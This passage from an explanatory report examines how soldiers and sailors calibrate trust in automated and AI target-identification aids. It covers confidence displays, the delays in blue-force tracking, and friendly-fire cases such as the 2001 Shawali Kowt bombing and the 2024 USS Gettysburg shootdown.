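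Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) compared this ideal with what people did in a simulated identification task with 24 participants. They varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately. The others had trouble estimating the aid's reliability, according to Bryant's summary of the work. People relied on aids they trusted, but their trust often did not match the aid's accuracy.

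*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research in which operators moved their threshold towards the aid's advice, but not as far as they should have. An operator in the village who moved only halfway, from a c of 0 to about 0.36, would be acting as if 35 percent of the people who did not reply were enemies, when the true figure is 23 percent.

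The same sluggishness appeared in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, published online in 2016. The experimenters biased the aid's identifications towards "hostile", towards "friendly" or neither way, and participants changed their own threshold to fit the bias, but not enough. The study suggests telling operators about a known bias. That seems sensible, because a warning that the aid calls too many people hostile is more useful than an overall accuracy figure, which would hide the direction of the errors.

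### When a stated confidence is calibrated

Newer aids attach a confidence to each label. One manufacturer, for example, described an aid identifying a T-72 tank with 80 percent confidence. Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the aid is right, so three in four of the labels marked 75 percent should be correct.

To check this, engineers group an aid's past labels by stated confidence and compare each group with the truth. Suppose an aid marked 60 vehicles "90 percent" and was right about 48 of them, or 80 percent. It marked another 40 "70 percent" and was right about 28, which is exactly 70 percent. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and gives each group weight according to its size:

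(60/100) × |0.80 - 0.90| + (40/100) × |0.70 - 0.70| = 0.06

The error of six points looks small, but all of it comes from the labels an operator would be least likely to question.

A useful aid has to be well calibrated and also separate its easy cases from its hard ones. An aid that marked every vehicle "75 percent" and was right three times in four would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give the operator no reason to look harder at one vehicle than another. Calibration also has to hold for each type of object that matters, not only on average.

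The aid's accuracy is hardest to check on rare types of vehicle. If testers find 20 ambulances and the aid identifies 18 correctly, its true accuracy on ambulances could be from about 68 to 99 percent. With 100 ambulances and 90 correct, the range narrows to roughly 82 to 95 percent. To avoid misleading operators, a display would need to show whether a 90 percent figure comes from many examples or only a handful.

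### Why confidence fails in unfamiliar conditions

A model calibrated in one place can be miscalibrated in another, even if the vehicles look exactly the same, because the share that are hostile may differ. Suppose engineers tested it where half the vehicles were hostile, and nine in ten of the vehicles it marked "90 percent hostile" were hostile. The odds started at 1 to 1 and rose to 9 to 1, so the image multiplied them by nine. In a town where only one vehicle in ten is hostile, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same image raises them only to 1 to 1. The screen still shows 90 percent, but the correct figure is 50 percent. A missing reply from a helmet device has the same weakness, because the chance that it indicates an enemy also depends on how common enemies are in the area.

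New kinds of object cause a different problem. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, note that current classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing environments that their training images do not fully represent. Part of the reason lies in how many classifiers produce their percentages. The model gives each label on its list a raw score, s, and converts the scores with a formula called softmax:

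p(label) = e^s(label) / sum of e^s over all labels

Raw scores of 4 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "artillery" become 94, 5 and 2 percent after rounding. Scores of -6, -9 and -10 give the same percentages, because only the differences between scores affect the result. An object labeled "tank" at 94 percent may therefore closely match a tank, or it may be a combine harvester that matches nothing on the list but resembles a tank slightly more than a truck.

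One simple way to correct a generally overconfident model is to divide all its raw scores by a number chosen so that stated confidence matches accuracy on test images. Dividing by 2 would reduce the 94 percent above to 74. The correction depends on the test images, so a number chosen from clear summer pictures may be wrong in smoke or snow. Soldiers had trained the Fort Carson model to label old hulks as tanks. Even if its confidence matched its accuracy on that range, there is little reason to expect the same match in a town, where a burned-out hulk should not be labeled a tank.

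According to Gardony and colleagues, software can respond to an uncertain classification by withholding the label or by showing the operator how uncertain it is. Withholding the label is probably better when the object is unlike anything in the training data, because a percentage would be hard to interpret. But the screen still has to show that something is there, because the operator could miss the object if the software removed it along with the label.

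The displayed confidence should also change as conditions do. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with pilots in a flight simulator, who used a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Pilots with the updated display had fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse a first response that was not working. This is good evidence for updating, although pilots handling ice have more time than a soldier facing a person with a rifle. The benefit also depends on the displayed confidence falling when the aid becomes less accurate. A recognition model that still showed 94 percent confidence in fog would encourage the operator to trust it too much.

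Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people have to readjust their reliance on an aid when its performance fluctuates or conflicts with other information. Feedback on how well they calibrate their trust may not help them do this. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), such feedback did not make people's use of an automated aid more accurate or add to the benefits of a more transparent aid. Operators may benefit more from better information about the aid than from reminders to trust it correctly.

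*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines users' sensitivity and calibration separately when they estimate how reliable an aid is. The distinction matters for design because an operator may notice that an aid has become less reliable without being able to say by how much, and that may be enough to decide whether to look again.

### Numbers, words, bands and graphics

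The same confidence can appear on a screen in several forms.

| Format | How it might show 75 percent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "75% hostile" | Looks exact even if few tests support it |
| Frequency | "3 in 4 labels like this were right" | Takes up space, and "like this" may be unclear |
| Word | "Probably hostile" | People attach different odds to the same word |
| Band | "Medium confidence" | Hides differences within the band |
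| Bar or dots | A bar three-quarters full, or 8 dots out of 10 | The operator may read it as the degree of danger |
| Degraded graphic | A symbol with part of its pattern missing | Hard to read in poor light |

Percentages are compact but often misread. Gardony and colleagues cite research in which frequencies such as "1 out of 10" communicated uncertainty better than percentages, especially to people less comfortable with numbers. A frequency also makes clear that the confidence level is based on past cases. Error bars are a bad choice for a weapons display because even experts often misunderstand them.

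Words that describe how sure the system is are quick to read, and an aid that speaks has to use them. But people can drop the qualifiers when they use these words, as may have happened with "unknown-assumed enemy" on the USS Vincennes.

Bands suit an operator who has only a few possible responses. If the operator can only accept a label or look again, the difference between 81 and 84 percent confidence is of no use. With a boundary at 90 percent, a confidence that wavers between 89 and 91 would make the symbol flicker between two bands, so the software should wait for a clear change before switching. Raw model scores are a poor basis for bands. A "high" band might start at the level of confidence soldiers say they require, but it should contain only labels that proved right that often in tests.

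The most direct evidence in combat identification is for graphical displays. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared four displays for a simulated rifle-mounted aid. Each showed reliability as either a pie chart or a random mesh that broke up as reliability fell, and either as part of the identity symbol or separate from it. Bryant (2009), summarising the early results, reports that participants told friend from enemy better with the mesh. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when identity and reliability appeared in one symbol.

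The advantage of a single symbol makes sense, because an operator cannot read the identity without also seeing the uncertainty. If the uncertainty is shown on a separate gauge, the operator can see the red diamond and never look at the gauge. The mesh result is consistent with Finger and Bisantz's finding on degraded icons, although both experiments were computer simulations.

A graphic can also combine too much information. A bar that runs from "certainly friendly" to "certainly enemy" is half full both when the aid has no evidence either way and when one sensor reports a friend and another an enemy. This hides the different kinds of doubt that Farrell wants the user to see, and an operator may read half a bar as a moderate threat. A pattern for confidence, with distinct marks for "sources disagree" and "nothing fits", would distinguish these kinds of doubt without a second gauge.

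Showing doubt may change how willing people are to shoot without helping them choose the right target. In a simulated infantry task, Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, made the visible features of friends and enemies less dependable. Participants told the two apart as well as before, but they became slightly more willing to shoot when the enemies' features were uncertain and much less willing when the friends' features were. Their rate of hits changed, but their rate of mistaken engagements did not. The comparison is indirect because the doubt came from uniforms, equipment and behaviour rather than from a display, but a display that shows only that a label is doubtful might have the same effect. The operator also needs to know what would resolve the doubt, such as a second camera angle.

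### Probabilities under time pressure

The most obvious objection to showing a probability is that a soldier with three seconds to decide will ignore or misread it. Gardony and colleagues tested something close to this in virtual reality with 36 active-duty soldiers, 29 of whom remained in the analysis. The soldiers watched a figure walk towards them from 50 or 75 metres away and judged from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. A box surrounded the figure, either alone or with a threat estimate shown as a bar or ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

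To encourage speed, the researchers added points and a small chance that the enemy would fire first. The average response took 3.3 seconds, compared with 15.7 seconds in an earlier version of the task. Neither display changed the overall error rate much, which supports the objection.

But the soldiers did not ignore the estimates entirely. For distant figures in clear, unmixed camouflage, about 18 percent of "enemy" judgements were wrong with the box alone and about 33 percent with the dots. (The dots are a safer comparison than the bar, whose published average lies outside its published range.) The ranges of uncertainty overlap, at 6 to 34 percent with the box and 20 to 47 percent with the dots. Gardony and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that soldiers trust the aid more when a target is hard to see. The increase could also lead to friendly fire, since every wrong "enemy" judgement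 here was about a friend.

The timing of the estimates may explain part of this. At a brisk walk a person covers only about five metres in 3.3 seconds, so many soldiers may have acted on the estimate while it was least accurate. A display could show "identifying" instead of a number until the estimate settles. That would delay the response to a real enemy, and designers would have to test whether soldiers waited or fired without the estimate.

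The evidence supports only part of the objection. People under pressure do use simple signals. Kogler's soldiers never shot a target that the perfect aid had identified as a friend, and using the aid did not slow them down. But people under pressure are much worse at combining a signal with the aid's reliability and the number of civilians nearby, and nobody should expect them to do that while aiming.

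Commanders can do most of it beforehand. In the village, a briefing could tell soldiers that most people there who do not reply are civilians. The screen could show "no reply" in a neutral colour, never in red, along with the share of known friendly devices nearby that have replied recently. A fall from 95 to 60 percent would warn soldiers that the aid could no longer recognise many friends. The Canadian reservists became more inclined to see enemies after reading a warning of a threat. A briefing about civilians might similarly make soldiers more careful, but researchers would need to test this with civilians among the possible targets, which Kogler's range did not have.

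## Showing where friendly forces are and how old the information is

When a soldier queries a helmet device, the reply or lack of one applies to the person in the sights at that moment. Blue-force tracking, which displays the reported positions of friendly units, can show those behind a wall or over a hill, but only where they were when their devices last reported.

US Army vehicles carried a system for tracking friendly forces in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A preliminary analysis in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* attributed about 11 percent of 115 US battle deaths in March and April 2003 to friendly fire, compared with 24 percent of 148 in the 1991 Gulf War. Tracking may have contributed to the lower share, but the two campaigns differed in many other ways, and the 2003 figure represents only about 13 deaths. Plavcan, an official who worked on the system, told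 the military communications association AFCEA that no unit with the equipment was known to have been in a friendly-fire incident up to then. But Plavcan cautioned that tracking was not true friend-or-foe identification, because the devices did not share positions in real time.

### How a position reaches the screen

A soldier's device uses GPS to find its position, adds the time and the soldier's identity, and sends a short message by radio. Other radios, and sometimes a satellite and a server, relay the message to someone else's device, which draws a blue symbol.

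| Stage | What can delay it | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The device finds its position | A restart, or satellites hidden by trees or buildings | Signals that bounce off walls |
| The device sends a message | Waiting for the next scheduled report | The device is in a vehicle and its owner is on foot |
| The network relays the message | Busy channels, hills, a broken link | A lost message leaves the old position on the map |
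| Another device draws the symbol | Slow updates to the screen | The software counts the message's age from its arrival |

Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, put the typical lag of tracking systems at several minutes. A device that reports more often has a shorter lag, provided its messages arrive. At company level, only 44 percent of Nett Warrior's messages did. Its radio reports every ten metres, so a soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second would send a message about every seven seconds. If each message independently had a 56 percent chance of being lost, the last three would all be missing about 18 percent of the time (0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56). On a straight road, the symbol would then be at least 30 metres behind the soldier. Real losses probably come in runs, since a hill that blocks one message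 is likely to block the next, so some symbols would be much further behind.

### How far a friend may have moved

The distance a person may have moved since the last report is simple to calculate:

possible displacement = speed × age

| Age of position | On foot (1.5 metres a second) | In a vehicle (10 metres a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15 m | 100 m |
| 1 minute | 90 m | 600 m |
| 5 minutes | 450 m | 3,000 m |

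A display could draw this distance as a ring around the last reported position. The ring would grow until a new report arrived, then shrink back. Its radius is r = e + vt, where e is the error in the original position, v is speed and t is the age of the report. If the original error is five metres and a soldier walks at 1.5 metres per second, the radius is 20 metres after ten seconds and 35 metres after twenty. The area in which the soldier might be roughly triples between those two times.

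The designer has to choose v. The last measured speed is a poor choice for a soldier who was standing still, because the ring would never grow, even if the soldier had since run across the street. The highest plausible speed is safer, but after a few minutes one platoon's rings could cover most of a handheld's map. The software could then replace them with a single outline around the group.

The age of a position also has to be counted from the moment the soldier's device determined it. If a relay holds the message for 90 seconds and the receiving device starts counting only when it arrives, the display draws a small ring around the reported position, as if it were current, when the soldier may be 135 metres away.

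Fading the icon takes up less space, but it shows only that a position is old, not how far the friend may have moved. An operator might also take a faint blue symbol to mean someone less certainly friendly. And fading makes a friend hardest to see after the longest silence, when the operator most needs a reminder. The icon should therefore never fade out completely, and the time of the last report should stay beside it. The closest evidence for fading is the success of the mesh symbol that Bryant described, but that symbol showed how reliable an identification was, and people may interpret a sign of age differently.

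Software can also predict a friendly soldier's movement along a road and move the symbol to the predicted position. This may be more accurate on average, but it makes the symbol look current even though no device has reported from that place. If the soldier has stopped to take cover, the last reported position is more accurate. A display that predicts movement should keep that position visible and mark the predicted one as a guess.

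### Two experiments with a query and a tracker

Bryant and Smith tested how such information affects decisions to shoot. Each of their two experiments had 24 volunteers, staff and students from a Canadian defence laboratory and local universities. In a modified video game, each participant guarded a checkpoint while computer-controlled figures walked into view one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in uniform, weapon, way of walking and whether they were aiming a rifle. The instructions described a planned attack on an orphanage, which participants could prevent only by stopping every enemy. Bryant and Smith added this urgency because fear of shooting friends had made people in pilot studies overly cautious.

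In the first experiment, participants worked without an aid, with a rifle-mounted query and with a handheld tracker, in varying order. A light on the rifle turned blue when they queried a friend and stayed dark for anyone else. Participants pressed a key to open the tracker, a map that showed each friend's live position as a blue dot.

With either aid, participants engaged more enemies and fewer friends than without one, and their sensitivity (d') was higher. The two aids did not differ significantly on any of these three measures, although d' was somewhat higher with the query.

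Response bias did differ. Without an aid, participants were reluctant to engage. With the query they were close to neutral, and with the tracker they were inclined to engage. (Bryant and Smith interpret a positive c as an inclination to engage, the reverse of the usual convention.) Participants shot fewer friends with the tracker than without an aid, but their greater readiness to shoot could become dangerous if the tracker's information got worse.

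The second experiment made it worse, by ten seconds. That was a demanding test of the idea rather than of poor equipment, since military exercises had treated updates within ten seconds as timely. Participants did four blocks of trials, always in this order:

1. The tracker showed live positions.
2. It showed positions ten seconds late, and nobody told the participants.
3. It was still ten seconds late, but participants now knew about the delay.
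4. It showed live positions again.

After Bryant and Smith discarded one participant's data for poor performance, 23 remained.

| Measure | Rifle query compared with no aid | Live tracker compared with no aid | Delayed tracker compared with live tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies engaged (H) | Higher | Higher | No significant change |
| Friends engaged (F) | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Sensitivity (d') | Higher | Higher | No significant change |
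| Response bias (c) | Less reluctant to engage | Inclined to engage | More inclined to engage |

Participants engaged over 90 percent of enemies in every block, but the delay led them to engage significantly more friends. Knowing about the delay made no detectable difference to mistaken engagements (p = 0.82) or response bias (p = 0.93). When the live positions returned in the last block, mistaken engagements fell to about their original level, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the increase.

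The second experiment did not replicate one result from the first. Participants who saw live positions of friendly forces were neutral or slightly reluctant to engage. The evidence that a live tracker makes people readier to shoot is therefore weak, though the evidence about a delayed tracker is stronger.

Bryant and Smith conclude that the delay left sensitivity essentially the same, but that is doubtful, because d' has to fall if people engage more friends and no more enemies. For example, if H stays at 0.95 while F rises from 0.05 to 0.20, d' drops from about 3.29 to 2.49, and c moves from 0 to about -0.40 in the usual convention. Either participants also engaged slightly more enemies, or their scores varied too much for the test to detect a fall in d'. If sensitivity did fall, the delay made people worse at telling friend from enemy as well as readier to shoot.

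The likely reason is that a late map shows soldiers where they used to be. If a friendly soldier leaves a doorway and walks 15 metres along a street, a map that is ten seconds late still shows the blue dot in the doorway and nothing where the soldier now stands. A participant who checks the map before shooting may conclude that the person in the street is someone else. Bryant and Smith could not confirm this because they did not record when participants looked at the map or for how long. They also did not analyse response times, so we don't know how much the map slowed participants compared with a light on the rifle.

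### Whether to mark the age of each symbol

A general warning is the easiest response to a delay, but it did not work in this experiment. The order of the test may have hidden some benefit, because the warning always came after a block of unexplained late positions. By then, some participants may have noticed the delay themselves or formed habits that the warning did not break. Twenty-three people are also too few to rule out a small benefit. Still, an army should not rely on a briefing or a line in a manual to make a map with old positions safe to use.

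Marking each symbol might work better, but Bryant and Smith did not test that. Their results suggest that a ring is more worth trying than a written age. Participants in the third block already knew that every dot was ten seconds old, so writing "10 s" beside each one would have told them nothing new. To use that number, they would have had to turn it into a distance, guess a direction and compare the result with the figure in front of them. A ring around each dot would show how far a friend could have moved, so participants could see whether the figure was within reach of a friend's last position.

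An age label may be more useful on a real network, where one position might be three seconds old and the next four minutes old. A general warning cannot distinguish between them. The operator also needs to know which friendly unit has stopped reporting, and a label can show that without hiding the map.

A proper test would compare plain dots, age labels, fading icons and rings, with delays that vary from one friend to another. It should vary the order of the displays and include civilians. Researchers would need to separately score the trials in which a friend has moved away from the dot, since an average over all trials could hide these dangerous cases. They should also check whether rings lead operators to mistake enemies for friends. A ring means that a friend could be anywhere inside it, but an operator might think everyone inside is a friend.

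### Empty areas on the map

In Bryant and Smith's experiments, every figure was either a friend or an enemy and every friend had a tracker, so when positions were live, a figure without a dot was always an enemy. Participants could learn this rule in the first block, but it no longer held once the positions were delayed.

Outside a laboratory, it is never safe to assume that anyone not shown on the map is an enemy. Civilians and many allied fighters carry no tracker, and a friend's device may have a flat battery or no signal. An empty area on the map means only that the network has no current report of a friend there.

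In the village from the earlier example, if the map showed 95 percent of friends close to their true positions, 23 percent of the people without a symbol nearby would be enemies. If delays and lost messages reduce the 95 percent to 60, the number of people without a symbol rises from 43 to 64, of whom 24 are friends, 30 are civilians and 10, or 16 percent, are enemies. A missing symbol is then weaker evidence of an enemy, yet participants who saw late positions became more ready to shoot.

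To discourage this mistake, the display should never colour an area as clear just because it contains no symbols. A count such as "6 of 9 reporting" would show that three friends are somewhere in the mapped area but their current positions are unknown. Shading could mark places that no sensor or person has observed recently, so that the operator can tell them apart from places that were observed and found empty. Someone may have entered an empty area since it was observed, so the shading should also show how old the observation is.

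Designers should also avoid building the participants' mistake into a decision aid, which happens if the aid raises the probability of "hostile" because no friendly track is nearby. An operator who then checks the label against the empty map may count the same missing report as evidence twice.

### A device that showed its own position

A position can also be current and accurate but appear in the wrong part of a message. On 5 December 2001, near Shawali Kowt, north of Kandahar, a US Air Force controller on the ground was helping direct air strikes against the Taliban when a B-52 bomber dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on the controller's own side. The bomb killed three US Special Forces soldiers and many of their Afghan allies, and slightly wounded Hamid Karzai, the country's future president. The Los Angeles Times article *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* reports that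 the Pentagon at first gave the number of Afghan deaths as six, but local people and Karzai's brother put it at about 25.

Defence officials told the newspaper in 2002 that the controller had changed the batteries in a GPS unit, which then displayed its own location. The controller passed on those coordinates without re-entering the target's. Stars and Stripes' *It was the mission of a lifetime* gives the same cause as a later finding and adds that the controller forgot what the device did after a battery change. According to Time's *The Curse of ‘Friendly Fire’*, the controller had not realised that the device would display its own location. Accounts also differ on whether the device was a GPS receiver or a laser designator that supplied GPS coordinates.

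The battery explanation comes from press reports and recollections, and some of the officers involved spoke before the investigation had finished. In Frontline's *Friendly fire*, General Tommy Franks, who commanded the campaign, still said it was possible that someone had entered the wrong coordinates in the aircraft. The bomb certainly landed on the position of Lieutenant Colonel David Fox, the Special Forces battalion commander, who told Frontline that it fell about two kilometres short of the target.

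Training can help a controller who does not know what a device does after a restart, but it helps less when the controller knows and forgets during a battle. A better display would help in both cases. Showing its own position is a sensible default for a navigation device, but it becomes dangerous if the same numbers in the same part of the screen can mean either the user's position or the target's. After a restart, the device should leave the target field empty until the user fills it again, and it should always label its own position as such. It could also show the distance from the user to the selected point, because "0 m from you" is much easier to notice than a few changed digits in a long coordinate.

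Confirming coordinates has to include checking whose position they describe. Fox later recalled that the bomber's navigator had asked for confirmation of the coordinates and that the controller gave it. Reading numbers back can catch a hearing or typing error, but here both people apparently had the same numbers and neither recognised whose position it was. A shared map could have shown the selected point on top of the controller's own symbol.

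A modern network could make this comparison automatically and warn when a selected point is close to a friend. The software should measure from the edge of the friend's ring, because a warning based on a five-minute-old dot could miss someone who has since walked 450 metres. The software still could not warn about civilians or allies without devices, like many of the Afghans on that hill. When it finds no friend nearby, the screen should therefore display "no tracked friend nearby" and never "clear".

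## Keeping a shared picture among many operators

A warning that friendly forces are near a selected point helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. On a fire-control network, one person may select the point, another approve it and a third fire, each looking at a different screen. Armies promise them all a shared picture, but the phrase can mean the same data on every screen, the same understanding among all operators, or enough overlap for each person to do their task.

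Operators can see the same data and understand it differently. Suppose a platoon leader, a mortar crew and a medic all see a blue symbol beside a farmhouse. The leader knows it marks a two-person observation team about to move, but the mortar crew thinks it marks a squad that will stay there. That difference could kill someone, because the crew needs to know where friendly troops will be in the next few minutes. The crew does not need to know the medic's route for evacuating the wounded, which would only clutter its screen.

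### Shared and distributed situation awareness

In *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a study for the US Air Force, Endsley and Jones (1997) limit shared situation awareness to the facts that more than one team member needs. Everyone who needs those facts should have the same awareness of them. If a co-pilot knows something that the pilot in command also needs but doesn't know, the crew's awareness is deficient.

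When two people need the same fact, they may both be right, they may disagree, or they may share a mistake. Endsley and Jones consider a shared mistake the most dangerous, because neither person has a reason to question it until an outside event exposes it. In their example, a two-person jet crew learns that it is off course only when an alarm warns of a mountain.

Researchers can measure shared awareness by asking two people the same questions and comparing their answers. Saner (2009) notes that the overlap matters only for information both people need for their tasks. Suppose a leader needs eight facts and a gunner six, with four in common. If they give the same answers on those four but one answer is wrong, a test of agreement alone would score them at 100 percent, although their accuracy is 75 percent.

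Operators who see the same data may still understand it differently. Endsley and Jones report that "engage" meant different things in the US Navy and the US Air Force, and that aircraft maintenance teams interpreted the same information differently. The maintenance teams also tended to pass on decisions without the reasons, so other teams could not tell when a reason was out of date.

A rival theory treats situation awareness as a property of the whole system. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, give the example of a fire crew with a handheld gas analyser. The analyser detects fumes, and a firefighter reads the level and decides to get out. The incident commander, who hasn't seen the reading, sees the firefighter pause in a doorway and changes the plan. Each has a different but compatible part of the knowledge.

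Stanton and colleagues applied this idea in simulators of a British frigate's operations room. An observer sat behind officers during air, surface and submarine threats and listened to their radio circuits, and the researchers interviewed an expert about the decisions involved. They drew a network linking 64 items of knowledge, such as range and intent. Twelve of these were hubs, with at least five links each. Five hubs were active while the crew identified targets and ten while it engaged them. Most information passed through two officers. The study described how one kind of crew works but did not compare displays or test whether better-distributed knowledge leads to fewer mistakes.

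Stanton and colleagues warn that people could confuse or mislead each other by trying to share all their separate views. They think it is more important for each person to know who is likely to hold which information. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), replied that criticisms of the original model rested on misunderstandings. Endsley also objected to treating awareness spread across a system as sufficient merely because someone in the system had it.

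### One picture or a view for each role

The two camps disagree less about display design than their argument suggests. Endsley and Jones proposed a common database with a display tailored to each team's vantage point, goals and vocabulary, rather than identical screens. A designer following their approach would start by listing the facts two roles both need, then make sure both people believe the same thing about them. A designer following Stanton's would map who holds which information at each stage of a task and make sure it can reach whoever needs it.

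Stanton, Salmon and Walker conclude in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* that no single theory is best. Models of individual awareness suit stable tasks with accepted standards, and systems models suit complex tasks that keep changing. Combat identification has features of both kinds of task. The situation changes constantly, but each vehicle has one correct identity, so operators' views are incompatible if one screen shows a vehicle as "friend" and another shows it as "hostile".

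A sensible design would therefore show a small set of facts to everyone in the same form and fit the rest to each role. The common set should include the positions of friendly forces and how old those positions are, the identity of any object that someone may engage, and faults in the systems that supply this information. A medic's screen can then emphasise routes and casualties, while a gunner's screen emphasises the area in front of the vehicle.

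Views fitted to roles can hide information that operators need. Endsley and Jones advise against displays that automatically hide whatever is unrelated to the current goal, because people may need information for a goal they have stopped thinking about. For example, a pilot evading a missile still needs to see the ground. Fitted views can also make conversation harder, since "the vehicle on the left" may be on the right of a colleague's map. Endsley and Jones suggest letting users switch to another vantage point, which would help when operators have time to switch.

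Endsley and Jones describe experiments by Wellens (1993) with fire-rescue and police teams in a simulated emergency. Giving the teams an audio intercom and two-way television improved neither awareness nor performance compared with text messages or no link at all. When time was short, people concentrated on their own displays, neglected information from the other team, and did worse. This supports putting the common facts on each operator's own screen, because operators under pressure may not have time to call up another view.

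Wellens also tested teams of one person and one automated partner. In these teams, a richer link made the distant team more aware of developing problems but made the team that already had the information less aware of them. Designers who share more of an operator's information should therefore check that the operator still pays attention to it.

### How one wrong label becomes a consensus

When several people read the same label from an AI aid, they can seem to be confirming it. Suppose an aid marks a vehicle hostile. A drone operator reads out "hostile", the platoon leader sees the same red diamond and agrees, and the gunner hears two colleagues who sound sure, although only the aid has identified the vehicle. The mistake resembles double counting of sensor reports, except that here people repeat the report.

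Suppose the label is wrong, and an operator who looks at the vehicle notices the mistake 90 percent of the time.

| How often each operator looks | Chance that one operator misses the error | Chance that all three miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 10% | 0.1% |
| Half the time | 55% | 17% |
| Never | 100% | 100% |

The figures hold only if the operators look independently. Operators who have already seen the red diamond may be less likely to notice that it is wrong, so the real protection is probably weaker.

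Endsley and Jones describe an exercise by Taylor, Endsley and Henderson (1996) that offers some evidence about shared expectations. Teams had to find objects, carry out a simulated bombing mission and reach a rendezvous on time. Some first watched a video that walked them through the mission. They did very well while events matched the video, but were far more likely to fall into traps when events differed. In weaker teams, one confident person with a wrong picture could mislead the others, and members who had contradictory information kept it to themselves. Stronger teams checked at each step that everyone had the same picture.

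The exercise involved people and a video, with no decision aid, but a display could support the same kind of checking. It could show "seen by 3, checked by 0" beside a label, counting only observations of the object itself as checks. When time allows, a second person could identify the object before seeing the aid's label, which would make any agreement stronger evidence that the label is correct.

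### The USS Gettysburg

At about 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18 jets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile arrived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by Houthi forces in Yemen, who had responded to US air strikes that night sooner than the crew expected.

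The Navy published a redacted investigation in December 2025. The fullest press account, TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, describes faults in IFF and Link 16, the cruiser's two main electronic means of recognising friendly aircraft. Aircraft use Link 16, a radio data link, to report their own position and identity, much as soldiers' devices do in blue-force tracking.

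Link 16 had deteriorated over several weeks. On the day of the shootdown it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., Marine Corps Times reports. IFF failed intermittently. The display sometimes showed old returns or omitted replies in the newer military mode, and the system sometimes did not match IFF data with the tracks that ships shared. Such faults are hard to notice because an old return can make the system appear to be working.

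The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working, and they believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown". Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. The carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information, and people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

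Someone else in the strike group had better information. At 11:25 the group's legal officer saw blue, or friendly, tracks where the display had earlier shown a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave an order to hold or cease fire, and both missiles had flown long before then.

This sequence supports Endsley's objection. The information that the jets were friendly existed in the system, but it did not help the first crew. Stanton and colleagues would not call that good distributed awareness either, since they consider the links between people more important than what any one person knows. On either theory, the cruiser's commanding officer needed that information before the launch.

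### Interface causes and command causes

The Navy blamed the commanding officer most heavily. Investigators found that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the available information, that the officer had low situation awareness, and that the watch team could not help the officer regain it. They also criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*.

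| Equipment and interface | Training and command |
|---|---|
| IFF failed intermittently | Crew members did not properly report system failures up the chain of command |
| Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly | The cruiser had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group |
| Operators on watch could not tell that IFF was not working | The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strike |
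| The jets appeared as "unknown" | The air-defence briefing did not reach every unit involved |
| Different units had different information about the same aircraft | Sailors did not challenge a doubtful decision firmly enough |

Causes in the same row are not paired with each other, and the IFF fault belongs in both columns because either proper reporting or a display that made the fault obvious might have alerted the operators on watch. The published accounts do not establish whether or how the consoles showed the fault, so operators may have had an indication and missed it.

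The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists as causes poor integrated training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group, but does not mention equipment. Yet a Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. Another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that Vincennes also carried.

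Better equipment alone might not have saved the jet. Investigators concluded that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That conclusion deserves weight, but it benefits from hindsight. Facts scattered across several ships look sufficient once an investigator has gathered them, but nobody on the cruiser had them all together.

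The criticism that the operators relied too heavily on the equipment is only partly fair. Sailors who had lived with weeks of faults should have doubted it, but the operators on watch could hardly adjust their trust to a failure they did not know about.

### What applies to soldiers on land

Soldiers can make the same basic mistake. If a friendly soldier's device stops reporting, that soldier becomes an unlabelled person on the map, and an operator who thinks everyone has returned may treat them as an enemy. A company that joins a new brigade shortly before an operation may not know the brigade's habits or which of its own devices are incompatible. A software fault could affect every handheld in a division just as easily as every ship in a fleet.

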